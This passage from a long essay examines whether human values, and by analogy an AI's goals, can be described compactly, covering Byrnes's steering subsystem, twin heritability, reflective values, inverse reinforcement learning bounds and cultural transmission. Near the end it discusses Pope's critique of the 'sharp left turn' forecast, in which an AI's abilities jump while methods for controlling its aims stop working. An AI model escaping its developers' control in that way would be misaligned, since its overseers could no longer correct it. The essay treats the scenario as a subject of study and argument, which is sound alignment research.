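Byrnes proposes that the innate instructions build a brain with two parts, a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. Genes set its large-scale layout and learning rules, but its fine connections start out more or less random, and its output is useless early in life. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits the genome specifies in much more detail. It runs innate reactions and sends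 the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to the part of a company's tax software that lists which form to attach for which state. No general principle yields such rules, so somebody has to write each one down. An undernourished animal, for instance, should feel hungry, find food more rewarding, become less fertile and feel less pain. An animal could not learn all these responses in time, because some of the benefits appear only over generations and some of the mistakes are fatal.

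His division also explains why mammals process vision twice. For a mouse, a dark shape expanding overhead is often a diving bird. Genes can connect an escape reaction to the response of the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual centre in the brainstem. They cannot do the same with the visual cortex, because no one can predict which cortical neurons, if any, will represent such a shape. Taste and smell also reach both subsystems by separate routes.

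This leaves the question of how a drive comes to respond to learned concepts. The Asterisk essay gives the example of a scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague he admires and feels ashamed. The steering subsystem produces the unpleasant feeling, but it contains nothing that stands for "scientist" or "admire". Byrnes suggests that the brain contains hundreds or thousands of circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem. A minimal version can be written as an equation. Let xᵢ be the activity of the i-th neuron in the learning subsystem, and let an assessor predict the steering signal s as

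p = Σ wᵢxᵢ.

After each event, every weight changes by a small amount in proportion to the error:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η(s − p)xᵢ.

Neurons that are active just before the signal come to have more influence on the assessor's prediction, and irrelevant ones come to have less. The genome doesn't have to specify which neurons represent "admired colleague", because the assessor receives input from many neurons and training strengthens the input from the useful ones. After enough training, the thought of the mistake alone produces the prediction, and the steering subsystem can respond to it.

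Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed cases. He thinks a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is otherwise safe, as when someone tickles it. An assessor learns to predict this reaction, first during peekaboo and, over the years, during jokes and awkward silences too. According to the essay, researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats.

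Songbirds provide evidence that the brain can base rewards on something it has learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times, while dopamine neurons signal whether each note is getting closer to the memory or further from it. The song is not in the bird's DNA, so the reward depends on a learned standard. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. However, a remembered sound is much closer to the senses than a concept like "admired colleague". The essay calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details".

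Byrnes guesses that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), while describing everything an adult likes or wants would take millions or billions. Five thousand lines of 50 characters come to 250 KB, one-thirtieth of Yudkowsky's 7.5 MB for all brain wiring. This comparison understates how much DNA the circuitry needs, because a line such as "emit a hunger sensation" doesn't specify how to do so, while DNA has to build the cells that do it. Byrnes also dislikes the word "crude" for this circuitry, which he considers intricate, though much less so than the desires that grow out of it.

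### Where the brain's cell types are

If genes specify the steering subsystem in detail and the learning subsystem only in outline, the two should differ in their cells. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a review that has not yet been peer reviewed, argues that they do. It draws on recent atlases of the mouse brain, for which researchers grouped individual cells into types by which genes were active in them. The atlases list thousands of types of neuron. The variety is greatest in the brainstem, hypothalamus and other deep regions, while the far more numerous neurons of the cortex and cerebellum mostly repeat a smaller set of types.

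The review describes the pattern as two power laws. If a region has N neurons of T types, then

T = cNᵅ.

The exponent α is below 1 for the learning subsystem and above 1 for the steering subsystem. For example, if α is 0.2, a region with ten times as many neurons has only 1.6 times as many types. If α is 1.2, it has 16 times as many. According to the review, a learning region grows by adding copies of a standard unit, whereas a steering region grows by adding new circuits for new jobs. Swallowing, one of hundreds of such routines, requires dozens of muscles to contract in sequence while keeping food out of the airway.

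Some of these cell types do produce drives. Stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents can cause thirst, itch, nausea or a state like loneliness. Doctors who stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus of patients have recorded despair, shame and extreme generosity. The steering subsystem seems able to generate quite complex feelings. But because an electrode activates these cells directly, the experiments don't address the problem Turner raised of how the memory of a public mistake would reach the cells that produce shame.

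The atlases support Byrnes's claim that the genome puts much of its specific design into the steering subsystem, but they can't confirm how much. A cell type is a group of cells with similar gene activity, and one drive may use many types or share them with a reflex. Much of the variety may serve breathing, swallowing and body temperature, and the atlases describe mice. Uniform cells also don't prove that the cortex learns everything from scratch, since identical cells can have different innate connections. According to the review, Byrnes contributed the idea of the two subsystems and helped with the writing, so its interpretation isn't independent of his, although its cell counts are independent.

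### What twins have in common

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected to the idea of simple innate machinery on different grounds, in his criticism of shard theory. This theory, which Turner developed with the computer scientist Quintin Pope, holds that people's values are learned patterns of response that grow out of a few simple innate rewards. Miller thinks this comes too close to treating the newborn mind as a blank slate. If the theory were right, he argues, genetic differences between people should have little to do with abstract values, and their influence should fade as people gain experience. He reads the evidence as showing that these differences matter a great deal, and that for many traits they matter more as people grow up.

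Most of that evidence comes from twins. Identical twins share essentially all their DNA, and fraternal twins share on average half of the variants that differ between people. If r_MZ is the correlation between identical twins on some trait and r_DZ the correlation between fraternal twins, a simple estimate of heritability is

h² = 2(r_MZ − r_DZ).

Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.60 on a questionnaire and fraternal twins at 0.35. The heritability estimate is then 0.50, meaning that genetic differences account for half of the variation between people in that population. The family environment the twins share accounts for another 0.10, and everything else, including measurement error, accounts for the remaining 0.40. Miller cites a 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, in which heritability averaged 0.49.

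Political attitudes fit that average. *Political Attitude and Fertility* reports estimates from 0.30 to 0.64 across different measures and cultures. For conservatism, *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* gives estimates of 0.65 for men and 0.45 for women from a large American study of twins and their relatives, and 0.56 for twins raised apart. It also describes an earlier study in which differences before age 20 appeared to come from the environment, and genetic influence became visible only afterwards.

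The evidence on moral attitudes is less consistent. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* separates a principled concern for justice from an opportunistic one and treats both as heritable. It says that genes typically account for 30 to 60% of the variation in psychological traits, and the shared environment for less than 15%. *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* reports that altruism is substantially heritable, increasingly so with age. However, Smith and colleagues (2016) found no heritability in Australian twins for the "moral foundations", a set of basic moral concerns that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others regard as partly innate. A reply on the website of Haidt's book *The Righteous Mind* objects that the first of their two questionnaires was too short to measure anything, so the study is little evidence either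 way. Miller also counts religious values as moderately heritable. Conservatism questionnaires give this some support, since they usually include religious questions, but their single score mixes religion with politics and morals.

The figures are open to dispute. If identical twins have more similar experiences than fraternal twins for reasons unrelated to the trait, the formula wrongly attributes the difference to genes. Charney (2021), in *Is This the "Golden Age" of Behavioral Genetics?*, questions the conviction, based on decades of twin studies, that almost all human behaviour is heritable. *Missing compared to what?* points out that one of the researchers who had found a strong genetic component in personality wrote 24 years later that the structure of personality was not the immediate consequence of genetic or environmental factors. But Miller's objection needs only a substantial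 genetic influence on values, which Pope readily accepted. Pope roughly assumed that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values.

### Influence without encoding

Pope could accept the figures without giving up his theory because heritability measures something else. It is a ratio of variances,

h² = variance due to genetic differences / total variance,

and it concerns differences between people. Hunger is about as good a candidate for an innate drive as there is. Yet nearly everyone has it, presumably because of genes that nearly everyone shares, so there is hardly any variation in whether people have the drive at all. A twin study of that question would find almost nothing to explain. A drive can therefore be in the genome and have no measurable heritability.

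A trait can also be heritable without being represented in the genome. Skill at basketball is heritable, largely because height is. Turner makes the same point about mathematical ability, which appears to be heritable even though our ancestors were hardly selected for doing mathematics. Small genetic differences in how certain brain regions learn could explain this. *Born to Fear the Machine?* is a twin study of negative attitudes towards AI agents. Our ancestors never met an AI agent, so any genes that affect these attitudes must do so through something older, perhaps a general sensitivity to being wronged.

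A common suggestion about politics is that genes affect temperament, which affects everything else. *Great minds think different* summarises Haidt's version, in which personality leads children along different paths in life that make some ideologies more appealing than others. This would help explain why heritability rises after young people leave home and can choose their own surroundings. But personality, as psychologists measure it, seems too weakly related to political attitudes to explain the entire effect. According to *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits*, most correlations between the two are small or absent, and the largest are around 0.3 or 0.4, where even 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation.

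Byrnes suggests another route, through differences in the innate rewards themselves. A girl might have reward circuitry that would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but grow up without hearing any, so she can't be authoritarian as a child. As an adult, she eventually comes across the ideas through meeting more people and reading more, and she likes them. Her genes have influenced her politics without encoding any political ideas, and their influence becomes visible only with age. Byrnes admits he doesn't know what kind of reward circuitry would have this effect.

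Miller also argues, without relying on twins, that the genome never has to locate the concept of death in a finished brain, any more than it has to locate the fingers on a finished hand. Genetic variants spread if they happen to build a more useful organ, whether or not anyone can follow the steps. Development can also rely on things every child will encounter, such as gravity and other people. Animals avoid predators, recognise kin and choose mates, so evolution has evidently tied behaviour to what matters.

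Turner agrees that selection has shaped people to avoid dying, but he claims it did so without a circuit that fires exactly when someone thinks of death. He adds that successful adaptations are easier to notice than missing ones. In his invented example, frogs learn that a certain undercurrent is deadly, but the undercurrent leaves no sign that an innate detector could use. Selection then has no direct way to make frogs averse to it, and a biologist who admired the frogs' many other instincts would never notice that this one was missing.

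Miller's evidence does not settle how many specialised drives people have. Heritable traits usually depend on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, and each variant affects many traits. This pattern fits the idea that genes adjust general settings of reward and learning, but organs with a very specific design show the same pattern. The evidence rules out a theory in which everyone has identical innate rewards and only upbringing makes people differ. It doesn't show that the genome contains a description of justice or conservatism, so the description of innate drives may still be short.

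### Finding a concept after pretraining

Developers of language models usually work in the opposite order from evolution. The *Cellular Scaling Laws* review notes that they apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers supply the reward, to a network they have already trained. It describes this as a shortcoming, because animals have many competing drives from the start. But the order helps with the problem of reference, because the network already has its concepts when developers decide what to reward.

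Order alone would not be enough. Some human drives begin at puberty, when the brain has long had a concept of other people, but the instructions for those drives are the same DNA that was present at conception, and it still doesn't say where the concept is. A developer can look. To find a network's concept of death, researchers can feed it many passages, some about death and some not, and record the activity of its units for each passage as a list of numbers a. They then search for weights w and a threshold b such that

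w · a > b

for the passages about death and not for the others. The result, called a probe, does the job of the circuit that Turner thinks DNA cannot specify. Because researchers fit a new probe to each network, it does not matter that the concept forms in a different place every time.

Developers can often specify a goal in words. For example, they can ask a second language model to score answers by whether they deceive the reader, and the instruction works because that model has already learned what "deceive" means. Later training can then attach a goal to a concept with a short instruction that names it, whereas evolution had to rely on a proxy and a normal childhood.

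Both methods can misidentify the concept. A probe fitted to passages about death may respond to funerals and hospitals instead, and a scoring model may classify deception differently than its developers would in cases they never tested. Further training can also change how the network represents the concept, and researchers then have to refit the probe.

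## From innate drives to values held on reflection

An innate drive does not fully determine what an adult will want, even if it attaches to the right things. People refuse food for a political cause and send money to strangers they will never meet. So the third premise of the genome argument, that a capable mind's goals can be much simpler than its world model, might hold for innate drives but not for the things adults care about.

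### Four things called goals

Reproductive fitness measures how well an organism's heritable traits spread through its descendants. No animal has to represent fitness, though writers often call it the goal of evolution. It is also easy to misstate. If fitness meant the number of DNA molecules, selection would favour cells that stored spare copies of their genome, which would take few resources. Cells generally don't store them, because a copy that never reaches any offspring doesn't help spread a trait.

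An innate drive, such as the one that makes sweet food rewarding, usually raised fitness in the environment where it evolved, but the drive itself does not refer to fitness. People have more learned values than innate drives. Byrnes lists a brand of chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbour Dani among the things he likes, and imagines adding 5,000 more. He thinks it obvious that he does not have a gene for each. Genes that affect taste probably help to explain why he likes the chocolate. If he had his first kiss by the river, that would have made him like the river a little more. Byrnes would call all of these likings desires, whereas Turner and Pope call them values, and this difference in wording has caused some of the disagreement over shard theory.

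A reflective value can also be a drive or a learned value. A mother may be born disposed to love her children, learn to love this particular child, and be glad on reflection that she does.

Some cases, such as contraception, are harder to classify. A couple who use it satisfy an innate drive while usually lowering their fitness. The drive still rewards sex, which for most of human history led to children whether or not anyone wanted them. The couple's other aims, such as time for their work, are learned. If they want to give their existing children a better start, the effect on fitness is less clear, because two well-fed children can leave more descendants than six hungry ones. It is also unclear whether a stronger wish for children would have made humans more numerous in the long run, because people with other interests built the farms and factories that now support eight billion.

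A dieter's craving for sugar comes from a drive that was useful when sugar was scarce. Her wish to diet may be only a learned value, picked up from friends or advertisements. It becomes a reflective value only if she thinks it over and still wants to diet. She may instead decide on reflection that the diet is making her miserable, and favor the drive over the learned value.

A hunger striker feels hunger at full strength but refuses to eat. If Byrnes is right that every desire traces back to innate rewards, his commitment to the cause also comes from innate drives, perhaps one for the respect of people he admires. He might even be refusing food only because his comrades would shun him if he ate. Someone who sees him refuse a meal can't tell whether he would endorse the strike after thinking about that motive.

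Concern for distant strangers raises the same difficulty. One woman donates after seeing a photograph of a starving child, and her reaction to the face is probably close to an innate drive. Another feels very little but sends the same sum every month because she has concluded that distance makes no difference to how much suffering matters. Unlike the first woman, she would keep giving if the charity stopped sending photographs. Neither gift is likely to raise the giver's fitness.

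### What endorsement adds

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, describes endorsement in terms of desires about desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand them better, but doesn't want the craving to move him to take it. When someone does want a particular desire to move them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

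Frankfurt illustrates the idea with three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The first hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain, but he always gives in to the craving. The second has no view about which of his desires he should act on, and Frankfurt calls him a "wanton". He counts animals and very young children as wantons, but an adult who reasons skilfully about how to get the drug can be one too. The third addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded.

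A dieter who gives in to cake resembles the first addict. A vegetarian who enjoys meat is different, because she may not want to lose the enjoyment. She has a second-order volition that her concern for animals should decide what she eats. It would be a mistake to infer her values from what gives her pleasure, or to assume that she must find meat disgusting.

On Frankfurt's account, a person can want a desire to move her only if she already has that desire. A second-order volition therefore selects among existing desires, so it takes little information to describe. Once two competing desires have been described, one bit can record which of them she wants to move her. A complete ranking of 20 desires takes log₂(20!) bits, or about 61. The thinking behind the ranking may have used everything the person knows, but the ranking itself adds little to the description of her desires. Reflection can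 add more when it produces new desires, as when someone becomes convinced that fish feel pain and starts wanting to avoid eating them.

Frankfurt also allows second-order volitions to be capricious. He calls them evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences, and they need not be moral. They are therefore weaker than reflective values, which require the person to have considered the matter.

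The philosopher Gary Watson raised a well-known objection in *Free Agency* (1975). A second-order volition is itself a desire, so it is unclear why it should represent the person better than the desires it is about. If the dieter's craving needs approval from a higher desire, that desire seems to need approval from a third, and so on without end. Frankfurt had written that a decisive commitment ends the series, but Watson replied that stopping there is arbitrary, as Peeters (2016) recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*.

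Frankfurt later compared the commitment with checking a sum, where someone who has no reason to doubt the result can stop even though they could check again. Later still, he appealed to satisfaction with one's motives, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describe as an absence of "restlessness or resistance". Peeters finds both answers inadequate and gives a version of Frankfurt's own example, in which a student is jealous of a rival's grade but decides to identify with a wish to congratulate him. The student may only be hiding the jealousy from himself and others. People can endorse a flattering picture of themselves, so the hunger striker's account of his motives also calls for caution.

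Watson separates valuing from desiring. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, yet place no value on doing it. A dieter may think that cake is good but that her health matters more. For Watson, reflection contributes judgements about what is worth wanting, and these judgements can themselves move people to act. If he is right, an adult's values include standards of judgement, which could take far more than 61 bits to describe.

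Neither philosopher's account depends on where a value came from. Frankfurt accepts that someone else might have deliberately created the willing addict's craving. Knowing that a person endorses their values therefore does not help determine how much of those values comes from the genome.

### The genome as a ceiling on human values

The post that added crop genomes to the human one derived its upper bound on human values from a hypothetical simulation of entire societies, with about ten gigabytes of input. According to the post, much of the DNA is probably irrelevant to values, which might lower the bound by a factor of ten or a hundred.

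Because no real reader could run that simulation, the post also estimates how much text an AI that is only somewhat superhuman would need. For the low estimate, it compares looking after people with looking after zoo animals. About ten thick books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine, or roughly 100 MB, should be enough to keep one species alive and tolerably well. The high estimate allows for 100 books of 1,000 pages each on each of 100 subjects, including medicine and ecology. That is 100 GB, or up to 1 TB with plenty of pictures.

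The high estimate is more than a thousand times the genome's capacity. The two figures are consistent because a description that is easy to use can be much longer than the shortest one. But much of the high estimate covers how to give people what they want. For example, a cancer textbook contains a lot of information about tumours but very little about why people want to avoid them.

A more serious limitation is that the simulation would produce a population of possible people. Identifying which of them has the same values as a particular adult would require describing her life in enough detail to pick her out. That description takes additional bits, as choosing a Minecraft seed does. For this reason, the post's bound excludes history and social context.

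Even the values that all humans share need not be encoded in the genome. Miller credits the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby with the point that genes can leave out anything every child will reliably encounter, such as gravity or other people. The simulated world would already include these regularities, so they add little to the ten gigabytes. The limit on shared values still holds if it covers the genome and the normal human environment together.

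### Values through a few channels

The 2026 post on low-dimensional bottlenecks argues for a much tighter limit. People's values are often inconsistent, which the post suggests is a sign of compression, though many writers treat it as an obstacle to teaching those values to an AI. If the brain's innate circuits influence learning through only a few channels, such as those in Byrnes's steering subsystem, their influence loses detail on the way, and what remains may be simple enough to infer from behaviour.

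To estimate how much simpler, the post uses a result from inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward function from observed behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were interested in tasks such as driving, where people trade off a safe distance, a reasonable speed and much else without being able to state the exact weights. They assume that the reward in a situation s is

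R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s).

Each φ is a known feature, scored from 0 to 1, such as whether the car has just hit something. The weights w are unknown, and their sizes add up to at most 1. The learner watches m complete demonstrations by an expert and then looks for behaviour that produces the same features on average. Abbeel and Ng prove that it will perform almost as well as the expert, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

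m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k/δ).

Here ε is the largest acceptable shortfall and γ sets how much later rewards count. Total reward can be at most 1/(1 − γ), so ε(1 − γ) is that shortfall as a fraction of the maximum.

For a shortfall of 0.1% and a 5% risk of failure, the calculation for 1,000 features is

(2,000 / 0.000001) × ln(40,000) = 2 × 10⁹ × 10.6 ≈ 21 billion.

For ten features it gives 120 million demonstrations, which is 177 times fewer. These results are close to the post's figures of 20 billion and a reduction of about 200. The post concludes that complex values would be hopeless to learn, while values with few dimensions might be manageable. It expresses confidence in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

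The numbers depend heavily on the precision one asks for.

| Acceptable shortfall | Demonstrations for 10 features | Demonstrations for 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 120 million | 21 billion |
| 1% | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| 10% | 12,000 | 2.1 million |

Raising the allowed shortfall from 0.1% to 10% divides the formula's number of demonstrations by 10,000, a far larger reduction than cutting the features from 1,000 to ten. The formula also shows only that 21 billion demonstrations are enough. The post treats that number as the minimum, but a learner might need fewer.

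In fact far fewer will do, under the same assumptions. Because the weights add up to at most 1, a learner that matches every feature's average to within some margin also matches the total reward to within that margin, however many features there are. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray by chance, then gives

m ≥ [2 / (ε(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k/δ),

which is the original formula without the k in front. For a shortfall of 0.1%, it comes to 12 million demonstrations for ten features and 21 million for 1,000. The reduction shrinks from 177-fold to less than twofold. This version ignores the computing needed to find the matching behaviour, but the post's argument was about the number of samples.

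The features are also given in advance. If one of them is "treats people fairly", someone else has already defined fairness, and the learner has to find only the feature's weight. The count k therefore limits the description length conditional on the features, and each feature can still take a long description. A chess program can sum up any position in one number, yet the rule for calculating that number may have millions of parameters. Likewise, when researchers find that one direction inside a language model tracks how good or bad something is, computing where it falls along that direction may still take many parameters. If a person cares about something that none of the features captures, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee weakens in proportion, and extra demonstrations do not restore it.

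A narrow channel can also carry a lot of information over time. Suppose the innate circuits sent the learning parts of the brain a single yes or no every waking minute. A child awake 16 hours a day would receive about 6.3 million of these signals by age 18. They could carry up to 6.3 million bits about which of her experiences were good, not counting what she learned from the experiences themselves.

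### One reward rule, two childhoods

A small example makes it clear why a short reward rule doesn't imply short values. Ana and Ben have the same innate rule, which gives a reward r of +1 for a smile from a familiar adult and −1 for a frown. Each of them assigns a value V to every activity, starting at 0. After each experience of an activity, its value changes to

V ← V + 0.1(r − V).

Twenty smiles in a row bring V to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88, and twenty frowns bring it to about −0.88. The adults in the two households smile at different things.

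| Activity | Reaction in Ana's home | Ana's value | Reaction in Ben's home | Ben's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singing | Smile | 0.88 | Frown | −0.88 |
| Wrestling | Frown | −0.88 | Smile | 0.88 |
| Sharing food | Smile | 0.88 | Smile | 0.88 |

Ana now likes singing, Ben likes wrestling, and both children like sharing food, although none of these is in the rule. They both value sharing food because their households have something in common.

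Now suppose there are 1,000 activities and each household's reaction to each of them is as unpredictable as a coin toss. The rule stays as short as before, but a list of what one child likes takes 1,000 bits. The limit has the same form as the one for a network's weights:

K(values) ≤ K(reward rule) + K(upbringing) + a constant.

A commenter on the low-dimensional post made this point about real brains, where describing a person's experience takes an enormous amount of information. The upbringing term can also be small. If a household frowns at anything dangerous and smiles at everything else, one sentence can describe its reactions to all 1,000 activities to someone who knows which are dangerous.

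Neither child in the example has reflective values. If Ana moved to Ben's home, her value for singing would fall below zero after six frowns, and nothing in her would resist the change. An adult who valued singing on reflection could foresee this change and avoid it by refusing to move or by singing where nobody could hear her.

### How long an adult's values might be

The third premise compares goals with knowledge, so it could still be true of adults even if their values are much longer than their drives. Byrnes's imaginary list allows a rough estimate. Suppose an adult likes or dislikes 5,000 things, that 16 bits pick out each one among the concepts she already has, and that 4 more bits record how strongly she feels about it. The list takes

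5,000 × (16 + 4) = 100,000 bits,

or 12.5 KB. That is a ten-thousandth of the 10⁹ bits that Landauer estimated for an adult's memory.

The list leaves out how her likes depend on each other. She may enjoy wine and driving but not want to combine them. Recording 4 bits for every pair among 5,000 things would take another 50 million bits, or 5% of Landauer's figure. Few pairs would need an entry, but some wants depend on three or more circumstances. Because 5,000 was a casual figure, these totals show only that the premise is plausible for adults, and they assume a world model that already contains the concepts.

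Arguments about an AI's goal are usually about what the trained system will pursue in use. If its weights correspond to an adult brain, its goal corresponds to an adult's learned values, and also to reflective values if the system has anything like endorsement. Innate drives correspond better to the reward that developers specify, and fitness corresponds better to the measure they use to decide which designs to keep. An argument that a trained system's goals have a short description can therefore use estimates like the 12.5 KB for an adult's likes, but not the size of the genome.

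The ceiling on shared values is relevant to a different problem, how much developers would have to tell an AI about what people in general care about. If the AI has already learned from most of what people have written, they would probably have to tell it far less than the genome holds.

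## How culture transmits values

Children get many of their values from their upbringing, and their parents invented very little of what they pass on. Parents speak a language, keep certain holidays and disapprove of certain things mostly because other people did so before them. Researchers who study this process treat culture as a second line of inheritance, separate from the genome, so the genome's size doesn't limit how much culture can transmit. For example, a Korean baby adopted by parents in Sweden grows up speaking Swedish without any change to her DNA.

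### Whom people copy

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson set out the standard theory in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). A person gets her genes from two parents at conception, but she can pick up customs and beliefs from parents, friends, schools or churches at any age, and she can later drop them.

If every child copied one adult at random, the share of people who keep a custom would on average stay the same. Boyd and Richerson showed that a slight preference for the majority changes this. Suppose that a share p of adults give meat to their neighbours and that each child watches three adults. When two of the three share meat, a child who copies at random takes up the custom with probability 2/3, and a conformist child with probability (2 + D)/3, where D measures the strength of the bias. When only one of them does, the conformist's probability is (1 − D)/3. The share in the next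 generation is

p′ = p + D · p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

If D is 0.5, a custom that starts with 60% of adults reaches 91% after eight generations. In a neighbouring group that starts at 40%, it falls to 9%. The two groups end up with opposite customs even if their genes are the same.

Children also prefer to copy people whom others admire. In *Prestige-biased cultural learning* (2012), Chudek and colleagues let three- and four-year-olds see bystanders watch one adult for ten seconds and ignore another. The odds that a child would then learn from the watched adult were more than twice the odds for the ignored one. An innate tendency to copy whoever other people look at would need few genetic instructions, like the chick's detector for large moving things. Children can learn elaborate things this way, including some that have nothing to do with why people admire the person they copy, so a boy who copies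 a great hunter may also adopt his religion.

Punishment can keep a norm in place even among people who would rather break it. If following the norm costs c, and breaking it brings a punishment of size s with probability q, a selfish person obeys when

q × s > c.

A norm can meet this condition without being useful. Boyd and Richerson made this point in the title of their 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. Punishing people also puts the punisher at a disadvantage, so the arrangement lasts only if something makes people willing to punish, such as a further penalty for those who fail to do so. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that our ancestors lived under such norms for many generations, and that those who learned them readily did better. On his account, people come to want to follow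 the norm, and many obey it even when nobody is watching.

### Separating culture from genes

Societies differ widely in what their members treat as fair. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich et al., 2001) reports on ultimatum games played in 15 small-scale societies. In the game, one player receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a second, anonymous player. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Two purely selfish players would settle on a tiny offer, but people in industrial countries typically offer about 44% of the sum.

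In the 15 societies, average offers ran from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga hardly ever refused a low offer. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players refused offers of more than half the money, probably because accepting a large gift there puts a person in debt to the giver. Offers tended to be higher where people bought and sold more, and where making a living required cooperation beyond the family. Individual differences such as age and wealth explained little of the variation in offers.

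The games alone don't rule out a genetic explanation, since many of these populations have lived apart for a long time. In *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality* (2009), Bell, Richerson and McElreath compared neighbouring countries using a worldwide survey of values. About 8% of the variation in survey answers lay between countries rather than within them, compared with about half of one percent of the genetic variation.

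Some attitudes have also changed too fast for selection to be the cause. Gallup polls found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021, about three generations later. Even if a single genetic variant produced approval and half of each generation left no children, the variant's share could at most double each generation, rising from 4% to 32% after three.

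Studies of immigrants' children test whether values persist when the surrounding laws and economy change. *Culture: An Empirical Investigation of Beliefs, Work, and Fertility* (Fernández and Fogli, 2009) examines married women in the 1970 American census who were born in the United States to immigrant fathers. Although all of them faced American laws and employers, women worked more if female employment had been high in their father's country in 1950, and they had more children if fertility there had been high. A one-standard-deviation increase in female employment in the father's country was associated with about 7.5% more hours of work, and the same increase in fertility with about 14% more children.

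Luttmer and Singhal (2011), in *Culture, Context, and the Taste for Redistribution*, found a similar pattern in European surveys. Immigrants from countries where people favoured more income redistribution also favoured more of it themselves. This effect was as large as the effect of their own household income, and it was still strong among their children.

These children also have their parents' genes, and values are partly heritable, so the migrant studies separate ancestry from present surroundings better than they separate culture from genes. Two details favour a cultural explanation. The effect that Luttmer and Singhal found was weaker among immigrants who had assimilated more, and the one that Fernández and Fogli found was stronger in groups whose members tended to live near each other. There would be no reason to expect either pattern if the effects were directly genetic.

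### Pope's estimate of cultural speed

Quintin Pope, who worked with Turner on shard theory, tried to estimate how much faster culture changes than genes do. His essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) discusses the forecast that an AI's abilities will at some point grow suddenly while the methods for controlling its aims stop working. People who make this forecast often cite human history, in which brains that had evolved over millions of years built civilizations within a few thousand. Pope thinks culture explains that jump, because humans pass on some of what they learn, while what other animals learn is lost when they die.

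He assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. The number of updates in one generation is then

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion.

If one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters lasting culture, culture receives 126,000 updates in the time selection takes to change the gene pool once. Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

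The length of a generation hardly matters, since using 30 years instead of 20 would raise the result by only half. The rate of two updates a second is harder to assess because Pope doesn't define an update. If an update is everything that changes in the brain during half a second, there are two per second by definition, and the number doesn't measure how much a person learned.

The share of one in 10,000 is an assumption for the sake of argument. Most of what a person learns, such as her native language, was already in the culture and adds nothing when she passes it on. A forager whose grandchildren live exactly as she did may have contributed almost nothing new. On the other hand, the calculation covers only one brain, and a large society has millions. If the rest of the calculation is right, the share would have to fall to about one in 1.26 billion before culture merely kept pace with genes.

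The most doubtful assumption is that a brain update and a generation of selection are comparable units. Pope thinks the brain's learning method is probably stronger, so each update would accumulate more information, but selection acts on a whole population at once. Bits are a fairer unit than updates. Landauer estimated that an adult's memory holds about 10⁹ bits. If culture passes on one ten-thousandth of that, it transmits 100,000 bits per generation. Culture's advantage over selection then depends on which estimate of selection's speed one uses.

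| Estimate for selection | Bits per generation | Culture's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's estimate for mammals | 1 | 100,000 |
| Hypothetical population of Hledík and colleagues | 600 | 170 |
| Their upper limit for 10,000 individuals, half of whom reproduce | 20,000 | 5 |
| MacKay's idealised rate for a genome of 6 billion bits | 77,000 | 1.3 |

The last two rows show how fast selection could work under ideal conditions, and its actual rate is probably much lower. Culture is therefore very likely faster, but Pope's factor of 100,000 combines a guessed share with the slowest estimate for genes.

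His history is also too simple. Young animals of many species learn from their parents, and beavers inherit dams. For more than a million years, early humans passed on how to make stone hand axes, but the axes improved only slowly, so handing down skills wasn't enough to produce rapid progress. Something else had to change, perhaps language, larger populations or the brain itself, and nobody knows which mattered most.

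*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) disputes the conclusion drawn from the arithmetic, not the arithmetic itself. Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable store of wasted learning to recover, because they already put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result. The response answers that AIs that produce training data for other AIs would be doing what human parents and teachers do. Pope accepts a loose similarity and considers the long-term effects of training models on other models' outputs hard to predict, but expects a smaller jump than the one culture gave humans.

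According to the response, reproduction does limit culture, since a religious order whose members have no children can grow only by recruiting. That limit worked better when cultures changed slowly. A culture that can change completely within one lifetime can spread values that lower fertility long before selection has any effect.

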